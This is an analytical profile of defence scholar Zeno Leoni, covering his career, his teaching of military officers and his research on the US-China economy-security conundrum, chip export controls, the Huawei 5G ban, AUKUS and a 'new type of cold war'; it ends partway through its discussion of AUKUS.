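# Zeno Leoni: career and research on US-China rivalry

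## Education, posts, teaching and public roles

Zeno Leoni is a Lecturer in Defence Studies at King's College London who specialises in US-China rivalry. He works at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom, where the university's Defence Studies Department teaches military officers, and is an affiliate of King's Lau China Institute. He published books on American and Chinese power in 2021, 2023 and 2024. He and Sarah Tzinieris, also of King's, have studied AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States launched in September 2021.

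Leoni came to write about technology through his interest in trade. He often writes about conflicts between a country's economic and security interests, which in US-China relations very often involve technology. For example, a company may want to sell advanced chips or telecoms equipment abroad while a defence ministry wants to keep them from a rival. Studying whether Washington can trade with China and contain it at the same time therefore means studying semiconductors and 5G networks. AUKUS also raises questions about technology, since the partners plan to share nuclear-powered submarines and other advanced military technology.

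Three terms recur throughout Leoni's work. A grand strategy is a state's long-term plan for using its economic, diplomatic and military means together. The liberal international order is the US-led system of open markets, international institutions and alliances that took shape after 1945. The pivot to Asia was the Obama administration's decision, announced in 2011, to make the Asia-Pacific its geopolitical priority. In *Interpreting the Obama Administration's Rebalance Strategy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Heritage (2016) dates the start of this change to 2009, when two wars and a financial crisis had fed fears of American decline as China was rising.

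### Doctorate and academic posts

The pivot was also the subject of Leoni's doctorate. He completed a PhD in International Political Economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other, at King's in 2018, according to *Zeno Leoni*, a profile from Security and Defence PLuS, a research partnership to which King's belongs. In his thesis, he tried to bridge Marxist theories of imperialism and mainstream theories of international relations, especially geopolitics, according to a biography on The Conversation.

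"Imperialism" in this usage means rivalry between states, with or without colonies. The Marxist part of the argument starts from the uneven growth of capitalism. Investment and industry gather in some regions and leave others, which over decades strengthens some great powers and weakens others. Geopolitics starts from territory and military position, so a scholar who wants to combine the two has to explain how a change in where things are made leads a government to change where it sends its navy. Leoni had tried a version of this in a 2015 article for *Strife Journal*, in which he set out to explain the pivot through "materialist lenses", using China's capitalist development and the role of American "state managers", the officials who run the state.

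This background is unusual for someone who teaches senior officers, and he has kept his ties to it. His King's College London profile still lists him in the university's Contemporary Marxism Research Group and Critical Global Capitalism Studies Collective, alongside groups on the Indo-Pacific and on economic warfare.

By July 2020 Leoni was a Teaching Fellow in the Defence Studies Department. That month he recorded a discussion of Britain's relations with China. King's College London's announcement of it, *Dr Zeno Leoni discusses the UK's economy-security conundrum in relation to China* (2020), contains two themes of his later books. One is the economy-security conundrum, his name for the difficulty of serving both business interests and national security when a rival is also a major trading partner. Britain was a good example because its politicians had been talking of a "Golden Era" with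 Beijing only five years earlier. The other theme is the possibility that American policy was leading to "a new kind of Cold War".

Leoni was a visiting scholar in defence and security studies at Nebrija University in Madrid in the academic year 2020/21. The author note in his 2021 book, *American Grand Strategy from Obama to Trump*, describes him as Teaching Fellow in "Challenges to the International Order", and he became a lecturer at about that time. King's lists him as a lecturer, but biographies elsewhere give him a higher title. A 2024 page from Taobuk, a Sicilian book festival, calls him "Professor of Strategic Sciences", which in Britain would be the highest academic rank. Some pages, including one of King's own, call him an "assistant professor", the American name for much the same grade as lecturer.

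In 2024 Leoni was an adjunct professor at the Republic of Indonesia Defence University, and he is a visiting fellow of the Nepal Institute for International Cooperation and Engagement (NIICE), according to his NIICE biography. In spring 2025 he spent a month at Fudan University in Shanghai as a guest of its development institute. He had met Wu Xinbo, dean of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, three years earlier and visited him there for a few days in 2023. In Fudan's *Navigating Global Shifts* (2025), an interview from the end of the stay, Leoni described discussions with Ma Bin, a Fudan professor, about whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea amount to a "bloc", and said that students had challenged him with good questions.

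The interviewer also asked about method, and Leoni replied, "I don't use a hard methodology." He said that he reads a great deal, starts from an argument and tries to develop it, and treats international order as the intersection of the system of states and the flows of the global economy over a long stretch of history. He also wants policymakers and the general public to be able to read the result. The books offer interpretations rather than a data set or a statistical test that would settle, say, whether security or commerce counted for more in a given decision. Readers can test these interpretations for coherence and against the historical record.

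### Teaching officers

The Defence Academy, at Shrivenham near Swindon, is the Ministry of Defence's centre for higher military education. Its Joint Services Command and Staff College teaches officers from the British army, navy and air force, and from allied countries. It prepares mid-career officers for staff work and planning, and a small group of senior officers for high command. King's provides the academic teaching, and its lecturers at the college are civilians.

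Leoni teaches "Rising China" on the Higher Command and Staff Course, his most senior audience. According to his King's College London profile, its members hold the rank of general or the equivalent and come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). He also teaches international security on the Advanced Command and Staff Course, a level below, and air power to Royal Air Force officers earlier in their careers. He teaches international political economy to civilian students online.

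So some of the people who will carry out Western policy towards China learn about the country from Leoni. They all come from one side of the rivalry, but during his month in Shanghai he had to present his work to scholars and students on the other side.

Leoni does similar work outside the classroom. He supported a study day on China at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British military operations overseas, and he gives a guest lecture every year at the Italian Defence Higher Studies Institute in Rome. Asked at Fudan what academics add to such occasions, he said that practitioners have daily tasks and protocols to follow and can fall into groupthink, and that an outsider can connect their questions to long-term trends. The claim is modest and sensible, since the public record of this work shows invitations and contributions but no decision that a government took on his advice.

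King's also lists Leoni as an affiliate of the Lau China Institute, its centre for the study of contemporary China, though Security and Defence PLuS calls this a joint appointment. He co-convenes the institute's policy brief series, "China in the World", which publishes short papers for officials on China's diplomatic, economic and security dealings abroad.

### Italy's forecast for 2040 and beyond

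Leoni's largest advisory project was for the Italian armed forces. Between 2020 and 2022 he helped the defence staff prepare what King's calls Italy's first future-trends document produced jointly by soldiers and civilians. Its Italian sponsors were planning for the years after 2040, and Leoni's biographies call it *Future Trends 2040+*. The English edition is the Italian Defence General Staff's *Future Scenarios Concept* (2021).

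A defence innovation committee drafted the document. It met weekly with outside experts, ran themed workshops, and used questionnaires in which participants assigned probabilities to alternative futures. The annex lists 21 experts from industry, law, research and universities who are thanked for their help, including Leoni, one of five under "Academia". No chapter is signed by an individual, so the views are those of the Italian defence staff, and readers cannot tell which sentences Leoni influenced.

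Even so, the document is a useful record of how a European military thought about technology and China at the time. The defence staff saw technology as central to competition between states and thought China had understood this early. They saw Beijing seeking superiority in 5G, technical standards, semiconductors, rare earths and quantum computing. They also offered a rule of thumb about quantum technology, that a country's geopolitical weight will grow with its computing power.

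They argued that Italy should seek "technological sovereignty", meaning enough national capacity in computing power, control of data and secure communications to avoid dependence on others. Slow procurement was an obstacle, they argued, because civilian research has overtaken military research, and armed forces that buy slowly will own obsolete equipment. They proposed faster procurement and open designs that engineers can upgrade piece by piece.

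The pages on artificial intelligence are mainly about how much control people keep. With a "human in the loop", a person makes the decision; with a "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself under a person's supervision; and with a "human out of the loop", it acts unsupervised. The defence staff expected a move from the first arrangement to the second, but they were not quite consistent about the third. In the chapter's survey of technologies they could not rule it out in some areas, yet a few pages later they found unsupervised delegation "not yet conceivable" within the same period. This is probably because a committee with many contributors wrote the text. The staff wanted an ethical and legal debate before the machines arrived, while also urging the use of AI at every level of the armed forces, from strategy to logistics.

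### Parliament, networks and public comment

In April 2022 Leoni and Raimondo Neironi submitted written evidence to the House of Commons International Trade Committee, which was examining Britain's application to join the CPTPP, a trade pact among countries around the Pacific. The committee later heard witnesses in person, including the three economists and regional specialists recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2022) that September. Leoni has also given Parliament evidence on AUKUS, in writing in 2022 and in person in 2023.

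The CPTPP is a tariff agreement with a strong security side, which makes it relevant to a defence lecturer. *The UK and the CPTPP*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that with Britain inside, the pact includes four of the Five Eyes countries and two of the three AUKUS members. China applied to join on 16 September 2021, one day after the announcement of AUKUS, and Taiwan applied six days later. Members deciding whether to admit China, Taiwan, both or neither are making foreign policy as well as trade policy.

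Leoni also helped to found the International Team for the Study of Security Verona (ITSS Verona), a not-for-profit association that began in 2018 between London and Verona. It brings together people from universities, governments, industry and civil society to study international security. Its president, Michele Groppi, is a colleague of Leoni's at the Defence Academy. King's still lists Leoni as executive director, but ITSS Verona's *About us* page lists Sonia Martínez-Girón in that post and Leoni as honorary president.

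At King's he leads a research group on "middlepowermanship", or how states below the top rank handle competition between the great powers. Its cases include Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the European Union. This research fits a forecast Leoni made at Fudan that governments will turn from large bodies such as the World Trade Organization towards regional forums and small groups that share a particular problem. Such groups can be awkward, as India's role in the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia shows. In May 2023, in a commentary for a University of Hong Kong magazine, he asked whether the United States could persuade India to help contain China. According to the summary on AsiaGlobal Online's *Zeno Leoni* page, the United States sees the Quad as an alliance for that purpose, but India may not.

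Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries have carried his comments, among them the *Financial Times*, the BBC, Al Jazeera, *Corriere della Sera* and the *South China Morning Post*. He also writes short pieces for King's website, and those from 2025 and 2026 cover a wide range of subjects. One is about how COP31, the 2026 United Nations climate conference, could help cities become more resilient. *BRICS after Rio* (2025) covers the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies started by Brazil, Russia, India and China that has since grown to eleven members. Leoni argued that the absence of Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin from Rio de Janeiro left the tone and direction of the meeting to Brazil's Lula da Silva and India's Narendra Modi.

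Two other King's articles concern the second Trump administration in Latin America. The first is about the seizure by US forces of the oil tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025. Leoni read it as a case of "grey-zone" strategy, meaning coercion short of open war, and pointed to the legal ambiguity and political risk involved. In the second, he argued that American policy towards Venezuela continues a long-standing strategy. He often looks for continuity between presidents; the title of his 2021 book includes "from Obama to Trump", and that of a 2022 article "from Obama to Biden". This approach avoids treating every news event as a turning point, but it can also make a real break harder to see. A reader who thinks that Trump has changed the aims of American policy, as well as its style, will want more than an appeal to long-term continuity.

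Leoni describes China more cautiously than the Italian defence staff, who called it a "revisionist" power that intends to stand beside the United States or replace it. His China-US Focus author page, *Zeno Leoni*, summarises a commentary he published in November 2025, which describes China's grand strategy as a deliberate balance. Beijing takes part in the global economy while resisting the constraints that the West has built into it. It keeps its intentions ambiguous, engages selectively, and avoids any confrontation that could put its modernisation at risk. Both Leoni and the defence staff think China wants more influence, but they differ over how much it would risk to get it. In Leoni's view, that risk is limited by how much China still needs the economic system it resists.

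## Trade, security and selective decoupling in technology

In *American Grand Strategy from Obama to Trump*, his 2021 book on the subject of his doctorate, Leoni approached American policy from classical Marxist theory, combining three themes: imperialism, the making of foreign policy and the ideologies of elites. The usual account of the pivot to Asia starts instead from the military balance. The Pentagon feared losing its primacy inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. The Obama administration planned to shift naval forces from an even split between the Atlantic and the Asia-Pacific to 40 percent in the Atlantic and 60 percent in the Asia-Pacific.

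This approach adds an economic cause. American companies wanted markets and places to produce, American governments helped open other economies to them, and the growth that followed in China paid for a stronger Chinese military. On this view, the United States sent ships to Asia to deal with a problem its own economic policy had helped create. The argument explains why the rivalry arose better than it explains when, since China had been opening to foreign business for about thirty years before the pivot.

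The main claim of Leoni's short 2023 book, *Grand Strategy and the Rise of China*, is in its subtitle, *Made in America*. In the second chapter, *Best friends, worst enemies* (2024 online), he credits China's leaders with the country's success after 1978 but argues that the West played a fundamental part in it. He calls the result "blowback". The CIA used the word for the unwanted consequences of covert operations, and the political scientist Chalmers Johnson later applied it to American foreign policy in general. Leoni begins his account in the eighteenth century. European powers and Japan tried to open the Chinese economy to profit from it, and the United States continued the effort until China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

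In *Review Essay 101*, written for the scholarly network H-Diplo, Zhiqun Zhu (2024) praised the book's treatment of the tension between economic and security interests. In the book, Leoni advises Western governments to retaliate where Beijing restricts freedom, cooperate where Beijing will compromise, and avoid fights over symbolic issues, such as Taiwan, on which China will not negotiate. Zhu found no clear answer in the book to how a government should balance the two interests in practice. The criticism is fair, and it applies to much of Leoni's work on the subject, which is stronger on why the problem exists than on what to do about it.

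### The economy-security conundrum

Leoni sets out the problem most fully in *The economy-security conundrum in American grand strategy* (2022), a journal article on policy towards China under Obama, Trump and Biden. It starts from two systems that overlap without merging. In one, which the sociologist Manuel Castells called the "space of flows", money, goods, people and ideas cross borders. In the other, states hold territory and their leaders decide who belongs to the political community. Leoni finds the same tension in the work of the Marxist geographer David Harvey, who contrasted the capitalist's continuous space with the politician's bounded one.

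The next premise is that Washington helped potential rivals grow by promoting open markets for decades. Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing served the short-term aim of isolating the Soviet Union, but Leoni thinks the long-term aim was to open China's economy to global capitalism. In 2000 Bill Clinton persuaded Congress to support China's entry into the WTO. Between the late 1990s and the end of the 2010s, Chinese military spending grew more than fifteenfold while American spending doubled. Unlike Japan and Germany, which had also become strong competitors with American help, China grew outside the US alliance system.

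Each president therefore has to balance profit against security, because restricting trade hurts American companies and an economy that drives world growth, while leaving it alone strengthens a rival. Leoni treats the balance as a spectrum. Security came first during the Cold War and commerce in the 1990s, and later presidents have been moving back towards security.

Leoni argues that economic and security interests are less separate than the conundrum's name suggests, because states promote and shape commercial networks. He adds that the conflict can arise between allies, when American security policy costs a friendly country money. The conundrum is narrower than the "economy-security nexus", an existing academic term for any effect, good or bad, that economic ties have on relations between states.

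Leoni developed the argument partly in answer to three realists, scholars who explain world politics by the distribution of power. Barry Posen, Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer blame American troubles on "liberal hegemony", the attempt to use American primacy to spread liberal values. They think this strategy overstretched the United States and that the country should give up some of its global commitments. Leoni agrees that the strategy drained American power, but points out that it also made the United States rich and powerful for decades. In his view, its main flaw was the deliberate integration of countries that could become rivals.

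If overambition is the problem, Washington can cut its military commitments and stop trying to remake other countries. But bringing troops home would not change who makes the world's electronics. On Leoni's diagnosis, policy has to address supply chains and technical standards, and he examines these in his three cases.

### Obama, Trump and Biden

Barack Obama's main instrument was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries that left China out. His administration turned to a regional agreement because talks at the WTO had stalled and the United States could no longer set the agenda there. The TPP required transparency from state-owned companies, a rule aimed at China. A large region trading under such rules would put pressure on Beijing to reform its state firms, which would then have to compete on terms that suited American firms.

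The technology in this case is mostly software and intellectual property. Leoni argues that limits on state firms served information-technology companies in Silicon Valley and other American centres. They also weakened a tool of Chinese foreign policy, since Beijing uses state companies for strategic ends. Obama warned in 2015 that if the agreement failed, China would write the rules instead.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP and used tariffs against China. In 2018 his administration announced an additional 25% duty on about 1,102 product lines, covering $50 billion of trade. It chose products from industries Beijing was promoting under "Made in China 2025", its plan to move into advanced manufacturing. The list covered aerospace, information and communications technology, robotics, industrial machinery, new materials and cars. Trump then threatened tariffs on a further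 $200 billion of goods if China retaliated.

Leoni saw this policy's weakness as its bilateral scope. Production runs through many countries, so a tax on trade between two of them leaves the rest of the network in place. The talks with Beijing never reached their planned second phase.

Joe Biden tried to involve allies. He ordered a review of American supply chains in 2021, and the resulting White House report recommended "friend-shoring", or keeping the production of important goods among friendly countries. Leoni concentrates on two projects that followed. Build Back Better World, later renamed the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, was a plan by the G7 group of rich democracies to finance infrastructure abroad, including digital technology. The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework covered subjects such as the digital economy and supply chains, but did not require its members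 to lower tariffs.

Leoni calls this approach "positive decoupling", a term he takes from the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank. In a 2020 report, the think tank accepted that Western countries could not end their dependence on China in every strategic sector. It advised them to force breakthroughs in frontier technologies that China did not yet dominate, rather than try to win back production of existing goods. The report came out before Biden took office, so the label is Leoni's reading of Biden's policy, not the administration's own term.

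He doubted that the policy would work. Britain and other European members of the G7 wanted its 2021 summit to focus on recovery from the pandemic, while the Americans wanted it to focus on China. South Korea, a guest at the summit, avoided choosing sides. The infrastructure plan depended on private money. Asian governments wanted access to the American market, which the Indo-Pacific framework did not offer, and the next president could scrap the framework with an executive order. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made allies more willing to follow Washington, but perhaps only for a time. They would also need convincing that the new arrangements could make up for the income they lost by trading less with China.

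Leoni therefore predicted that decoupling would continue but be highly selective. It would probably affect only some strategic industries, such as semiconductors, and above all next-generation technology and the green economy.

### Did Trump reverse American strategy?

Leoni argues that the three presidents used different policies for the same long-term ends. In *Economy and National Security* (2024), a study for the German research institute SWP, Laura von Daniels sees a sharper break. She describes Trump as the first president since Nixon to reverse American strategy towards Beijing. His 2017 national security strategy was the first to name China as the greatest threat.

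Official language supports her on this. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025), the 2010 US national security strategy called for deeper cooperation with China. By 2017 the US government described China as a "strategic competitor", and in 2022 as the only competitor with both the intent and the power to reshape the international order.

The two scholars agree more on what came after Trump. Von Daniels writes that Biden kept Trump's course and tightened some of his measures, and that tariffs stayed on about two-thirds of imports from China. In the *Introduction* (2024 online) to his 2023 book, Leoni likewise describes a firm line on China as long-term American policy, which Trump had made almost a personal matter and Biden spread across the main government agencies. Von Daniels also gives Leoni some support on the earlier period, as she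 finds a growing willingness under Obama to use economic coercion for technological supremacy.

Leoni's claim is weaker on the change from Obama to Trump, which is the real dispute. He defines the common aim as making China follow free-market rules or else separating it from the West, especially in strategic industries. This definition is hard to contradict because a policy that draws China in and one that shuts it out both count as continuity. The TPP at least gave Beijing an incentive to reform, which a ban on selling China advanced chips does not.

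Leoni's choice of cases also obscures part of the change. He mainly compares trade agreements, tariffs and infrastructure, and says little about Trump's export controls, investment restrictions and sanctions. Von Daniels argues that these measures attracted less attention than the tariffs but altered trade more deeply and for longer, above all in new technologies.

### Semiconductors after 2022

The omission is most striking for semiconductors. In October 2022, the month before Leoni's article appeared, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of certain chips, computer systems containing them, and the equipment that makes them. One aim, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was to hold back Chinese artificial intelligence and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. The article does not mention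 the rule, though the rule would have been its best example. Since the restrictions were already in place, decoupling in semiconductors was hardly a prediction by the time the article was published. It was still unclear whether decoupling would stay selective.

Under Biden it largely did. The administration called its method a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in most others. The costs fit Leoni's framework. Chipmaking equipment is one of the few areas in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing, and the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls did major damage to those companies.

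Allies were also a problem. CSIS points out in *Balancing the Ledger* that European and Asian governments did not copy the American practice of applying controls beyond their own borders, so their companies could keep trading with China through subsidiaries abroad. Leoni had seen a similar difficulty in Biden's other projects, where partners shared Washington's worries but were not always as willing to lose business.

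Analysts dispute how well the controls worked. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, its return to 5G phones after years of American restrictions on its chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by CSIS, treated the launch as a matter of national security, but CSIS also judged that the controls had significantly affected China's chip industry. In testimony prepared for a congressional hearing, McGuire (2025) called controls on chipmaking equipment the most decisive American lever in the technology competition. Huawei could launch a successful phone while China's chip industry remained constrained, because a country can make some good chips and still lack enough of the best ones.

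The tariffs of 2025 are harder to fit into the forecast. They covered goods in general, and the trade specialist Bill Reinsch said in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* that tariffs at that level would prohibit most trade between the two countries if they stayed in place, but not all of them did. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both sides promised to roll back tariffs and suspend restrictions, according to the consultancy APCO's *Negotiating Power* (2025), which called the result a "fragile détente".

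Leoni had allowed for something like this in May 2023, when he told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that the outcome would depend on the scale and type of decoupling (*Everyday items to be unaffordable for Americans if US-China decoupling goes ahead*, 2023). In one scenario, restrictions would apply only to areas such as telecommunications and semiconductors, and not to investment, travel or other goods. But if trade relations collapsed, everyday items could become too expensive for many Americans. The first scenario was already a little too simple, because Washington was using investment controls as well as export controls. The warning about prices holds up better because it helps explain why a government might pull back from broad tariffs.

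Policy on chips also became less consistent in 2025. In *Three Questions to Emily Benson*, Institut Montaigne asked the export-control specialist about an administration that was tightening and loosening its controls at the same time. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), the Washington technology think tank ITIF urged the government to stop asking chipmakers for a percentage of their export revenue. ITIF preferred ordinary taxes to special deals with companies that need official approval.

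The revenue deals complicate Leoni's model, in which companies usually pursue profit and the state pursues security. When the state takes a share of the sales it is supposed to control, it has a financial reason to approve them, and the conflict between profit and security then arises within the government.

Leoni correctly predicted that semiconductors would be at the centre and that interdependence would limit a wider separation. He was wrong, at least for some months of 2025, to expect that only a few strategic industries would feel the effects. The reversals later that year also suggest that decoupling has been less steady than he expected.

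In November 2025, days after the Busan meeting, Leoni suggested in *What Contemporary International Crises Tell Us About China's Grand Strategy* (2025) that Washington should manage China's contradictions instead of trying to make it either a full partner or a clear enemy. He thought Trump's second administration might be moving in that direction more than Biden's had, but that it was too soon to tell. The piece is mainly about China's own balancing act, which extends to technology, where Beijing contests American dominance. Leoni does not appear to have commented publicly on AI specifically.

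### Britain, Huawei and 5G

Leoni's second example is Britain's dispute over its mobile network. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G equipment. Leoni discussed the decision while it was still in force, in *The end of the 'Golden era'?*, a 2020 article for King's College London. He described a divided country. Banks and large companies with business in China favoured engagement, and David Cameron's governments had encouraged Chinese investment in projects such as the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The intelligence agencies warned about Huawei, and in March about forty Conservative members of parliament rebelled against the decision.

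Leoni wrote that "China is not so much driving a wedge between countries, but within countries." He expected Britain to decide case by case whether to cooperate with Beijing, and to muddle through for a while because it had no proper strategy.

The compromise on Huawei soon collapsed. In July 2020 the government barred mobile companies from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by 2027, as Aspenia Online reported in *London calling Huawei out* (2020). In *The China-Factor* (2021), its introduction to a panel that Leoni chaired, the British International Studies Association called the ban one of two high points in the tension between Britain's economic and security interests. The other was the Integrated Review of 2021, a statement of foreign and defence policy in which the government called China the biggest state-based threat to Britain's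 economic security.

Leoni returned to the subject in a journal article with almost the same title, *The end of the "Golden Era"?* (2022). He argued that official policy had changed, mainly because of American pressure, from friendship to diplomatic and military tension and closer scrutiny of economic ties, but that the structure of the economic relationship had not changed.

The Huawei ban fits this argument quite well. It was selective decoupling in practice, severe for one company in one technology while trade in most other things continued. But Britain arrived at it through a sudden reversal, not the careful strategy Leoni had asked for. The ban also illustrates the external side of the conundrum, in which an ally bears some of the burden of American security policy. Leoni emphasizes Washington's role, but the domestic opposition he had described two years earlier also mattered. The rebels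 in parliament and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to worry about who built the network.

### Decoupling as a last resort

Leoni later placed decoupling in the wider study of sanctions. *Sanctions when Sanctions Fail*, a chapter he wrote with Mariam Qureshi and Sandra Watson Parcels, argues that governments turn to decoupling when other ways of persuading or coercing a rival have failed. An ordinary sanction uses economic interdependence as a threat, and the threat lasts only as long as the interdependence does. A government that decouples gives up some of its future influence, so it has reason to try other measures first.

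In the chapter, Leoni and colleagues also extend the claim of continuity, tracing American decoupling to Obama's first term and the idea of the TPP. They see Biden's version as more sophisticated. They think the policy has become ingrained whether or not it works, because it serves the larger goal of keeping American dominance in technology.

These two arguments are in tension. Leoni's own article had presented the TPP as an attempt to persuade China to reform, so if decoupling is what remains after persuasion has failed, it is odd to say that it began with the TPP. The arguments are compatible if the TPP was preparation, a set of rules that could draw China in or, if it refused, leave it outside. But that reading depends largely on what officials intended in Obama's first term, which the later policy cannot prove.

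The paper ends with the hypothesis that the world may be heading for an "Iron Curtain 2.0", with states divided into spheres of influence. Sanctions would matter less in such a world, because countries that trade little with each other have little to withhold. China would also have to give up markets on which, according to Leoni in 2025, its modernisation still depends.

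## The new type of cold war and the AUKUS club

Leoni's third book, *A New Cold War* (Leoni, 2024), is about how far the United States and China have moved towards a divided world. He calls their relationship a "marriage of convenience" that has combined cooperation and competition for years and may be close to its end. He thinks that the two countries are now in a "new type of cold war", in which deterrence and competition work differently than they did between Washington and Moscow, and that rival blocs could return.

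### A cold war and the Cold War

Leoni starts by distinguishing the Cold War, the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991, from a cold war, a kind of relationship of which that confrontation is one example. The obvious objection to calling the US-China rivalry a cold war is that the United States trades a great deal with China but hardly traded with the Soviet Union. A simple comparison of the two rivalries would soon end the discussion, so Leoni instead asks what made the earlier one a cold war.

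His answer is in the second chapter, *Coopetition in International Relations and the New Cold War* (2025 online). "Coopetition" is a term from business studies for competing and cooperating at the same time. Pressures towards conflict existed alongside restraint, or even cooperation, which kept intense competition from turning into war. The rivalry was also systemic, in that alliances, multilateral institutions and globalization shaped what the rivals did, and the rivals' actions could change the whole international system.

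Under this definition, trade with China is no longer evidence against calling the rivalry a cold war, because trade may be one of the things that keep it cold. The systemic condition also stops the definition from covering every tense border. The definition is still broad, since it would arguably have included Britain and Germany before 1914, which traded heavily, competed at sea and got through several crises without fighting until they went to war. Identifying a cold war this way therefore doesn't show whether it will stay cold.

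The "marriage of convenience" describes how US and Chinese grand strategies fitted together after the rapprochement of 1972. Washington wanted to tie China's prosperity to a US-led order, and Beijing wanted to modernise through contact with the world economy. Neither had to trust the other. But if mutual gain helps restrain the two countries, ending this arrangement would remove that restraint. Their rivalry would then look more like the original Cold War, with military deterrence as the main restraint.

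### Control of a shared network

Fear of nuclear war did much to restrain both sides in the old Cold War. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, but each can damage the other's economy too, usually while doing some harm to its own. Leoni covers this subject in the fourth chapter of *A New Cold War*, whose title places "weaponized economic interdependence" between competition and restraint.

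The concept of weaponized interdependence comes from a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it. Economic networks tend to grow around a few central points, such as a payment system or a supplier that everyone uses. A government with legal authority over such a point can order the companies there to hand over information or cut someone off. The victim cannot easily leave the network, because the alternatives are worse or do not exist.

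Chipmaking is a good example. Advanced chips require highly specialised machines, mostly made by companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The US government can restrict American firms, but a Chinese factory could still buy from the other two countries, so the three governments agreed to align their export restrictions. Leoni cited this pact in March 2024 in evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. He counted it as progress in coordination but complained that such groups were too small to compete with China. The case also shows that a country that wants to use a network as a weapon may need a club because its allies often control some of the central points.

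The same dependence discourages governments from using the weapon freely. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses sales and gives the customer a reason to build a substitute. The customer may also control something the supplier needs. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and weapons. American manufacturers had few other sources. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 cover story for *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States was finding out what it is like to have this weapon used against it.

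Leoni applied the idea to technical rules in July 2023, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked about China's role in regulating AI. Britain was planning an international summit on AI safety, and he thought China was unlikely to engage further. He said governments now understood that interdependence can create unequal relationships, and that China prefers to build its own international regimes where it cannot impose its own standards. He added, "I do not know so much about AI". Contrary to his expectation, China attended the summit that November and signed its declaration. But two weeks earlier it had announced its own global AI governance initiative, which fits his broader point about China's behaviour.

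Francesco Lizzi reviewed the book for *The International Spectator* under the title *A New Cold War or a Weaponised Stalemate?* (2026). He calls it a "thought-provoking" contribution and credits Leoni with drawing on both the historical Cold War and the broader concept to explain how structured competition and persistent cooperation coexist. The stalemate in the review's title is a serious alternative, and it requires only that each side can hurt the other and neither can win. The Busan truce between Trump and Xi looks rather like that. A cold war in Leoni's sense also involves the international system, and his forecast of blocs requires other countries to take sides. The behaviour of third countries is therefore the best evidence for choosing between the two descriptions.

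### China without a bloc

China's own conduct is hard to reconcile with the forecast. In his November 2025 article on Chinese grand strategy, Leoni examined several crises and found that Beijing avoided commitments in each. After Russia invaded Ukraine, China voiced concern about NATO's expansion and called for diplomacy but did not supply weapons, a position some observers call "pro-Russian neutrality". On Gaza, it called for a permanent ceasefire but made no serious effort to persuade Israel. It shields North Korea from sanctions but also condemns its missile tests.

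Leoni traces this balancing act to the First Opium War of 1839–42, which left China's leaders both needing and distrusting the outside world. The United States is now China's greatest external challenge, but it also guarantees an international order that China cannot disrupt without harming itself. Beijing therefore prepares alternatives in case the West shuts it out, such as the Belt and Road infrastructure programme and RCEP, a trade agreement among Asia-Pacific countries.

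Leoni thinks this ambiguity may help keep the peace, because a government that has made no clear commitment in a crisis is less likely to be dragged into a confrontation with Washington. Pressing Beijing to choose sides would therefore be a mistake. He accepts that China is careful partly because its capabilities are limited, but he calls the restraint a calculated choice and expects it to last as China grows stronger.

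His 2024 evidence to the Joint Committee fits this picture, although he spoke of "blocs". He said they were returning "within the limits" of a world much more globalised than it was 30 years ago. In his account, the West had economic troubles but recognised the United States as its leader. No country had emerged as leader on the Eurasian side, and China does not make formal alliances. This is closer to one bloc and a loose set of partners than to the two camps of the Cold War.

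### AUKUS and its technologies

Leoni's research with Sarah Tzinieris is about the Western side. Their main example is AUKUS, which has two parts, or "pillars".

Pillar I will give Australia submarines that run on nuclear power but carry conventional weapons. Nuclear propulsion lets a submarine stay submerged and far from home for long periods. Under the plan the partners announced in March 2023, Australia will receive three American Virginia-class submarines in the early 2030s, with an option to buy two more. British and Australian shipyards will build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, to a British design, with a Rolls-Royce reactor and technology from all three countries. The Royal Navy expects its first in the late 2030s and Australia in the early 2040s. Australia plans to build up to eight, and the last may not be ready until the 2060s. The estimated cost to Australia is AU$368 billion.

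Pillar II covers joint work on advanced military technology. In *Unravelling the AUKUS Security Pact*, a 2023 interview for King's College London, Tzinieris lists cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence and autonomy, quantum technologies, undersea capabilities, and hypersonic missiles and the means to counter them. Leoni said in the same interview that these technologies might arrive much sooner than Australia's submarines and matter just as much. He also warned that each country might hesitate to share its most sensitive technology with the others. He thought China and Russia were ahead on hypersonic missiles, so the partners would first have to catch up.

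### An order built by exclusion

In *Fortress AUKUS*, Tzinieris and Leoni (2025) first argue that AUKUS is part of an American effort at "order-engineering", the deliberate reshaping of international order, here by building groups that leave a rival out. They think Washington and its allies are defending an existing imbalance of power that favours them, although official language often presents American policy in the Indo-Pacific as a search for a balance.

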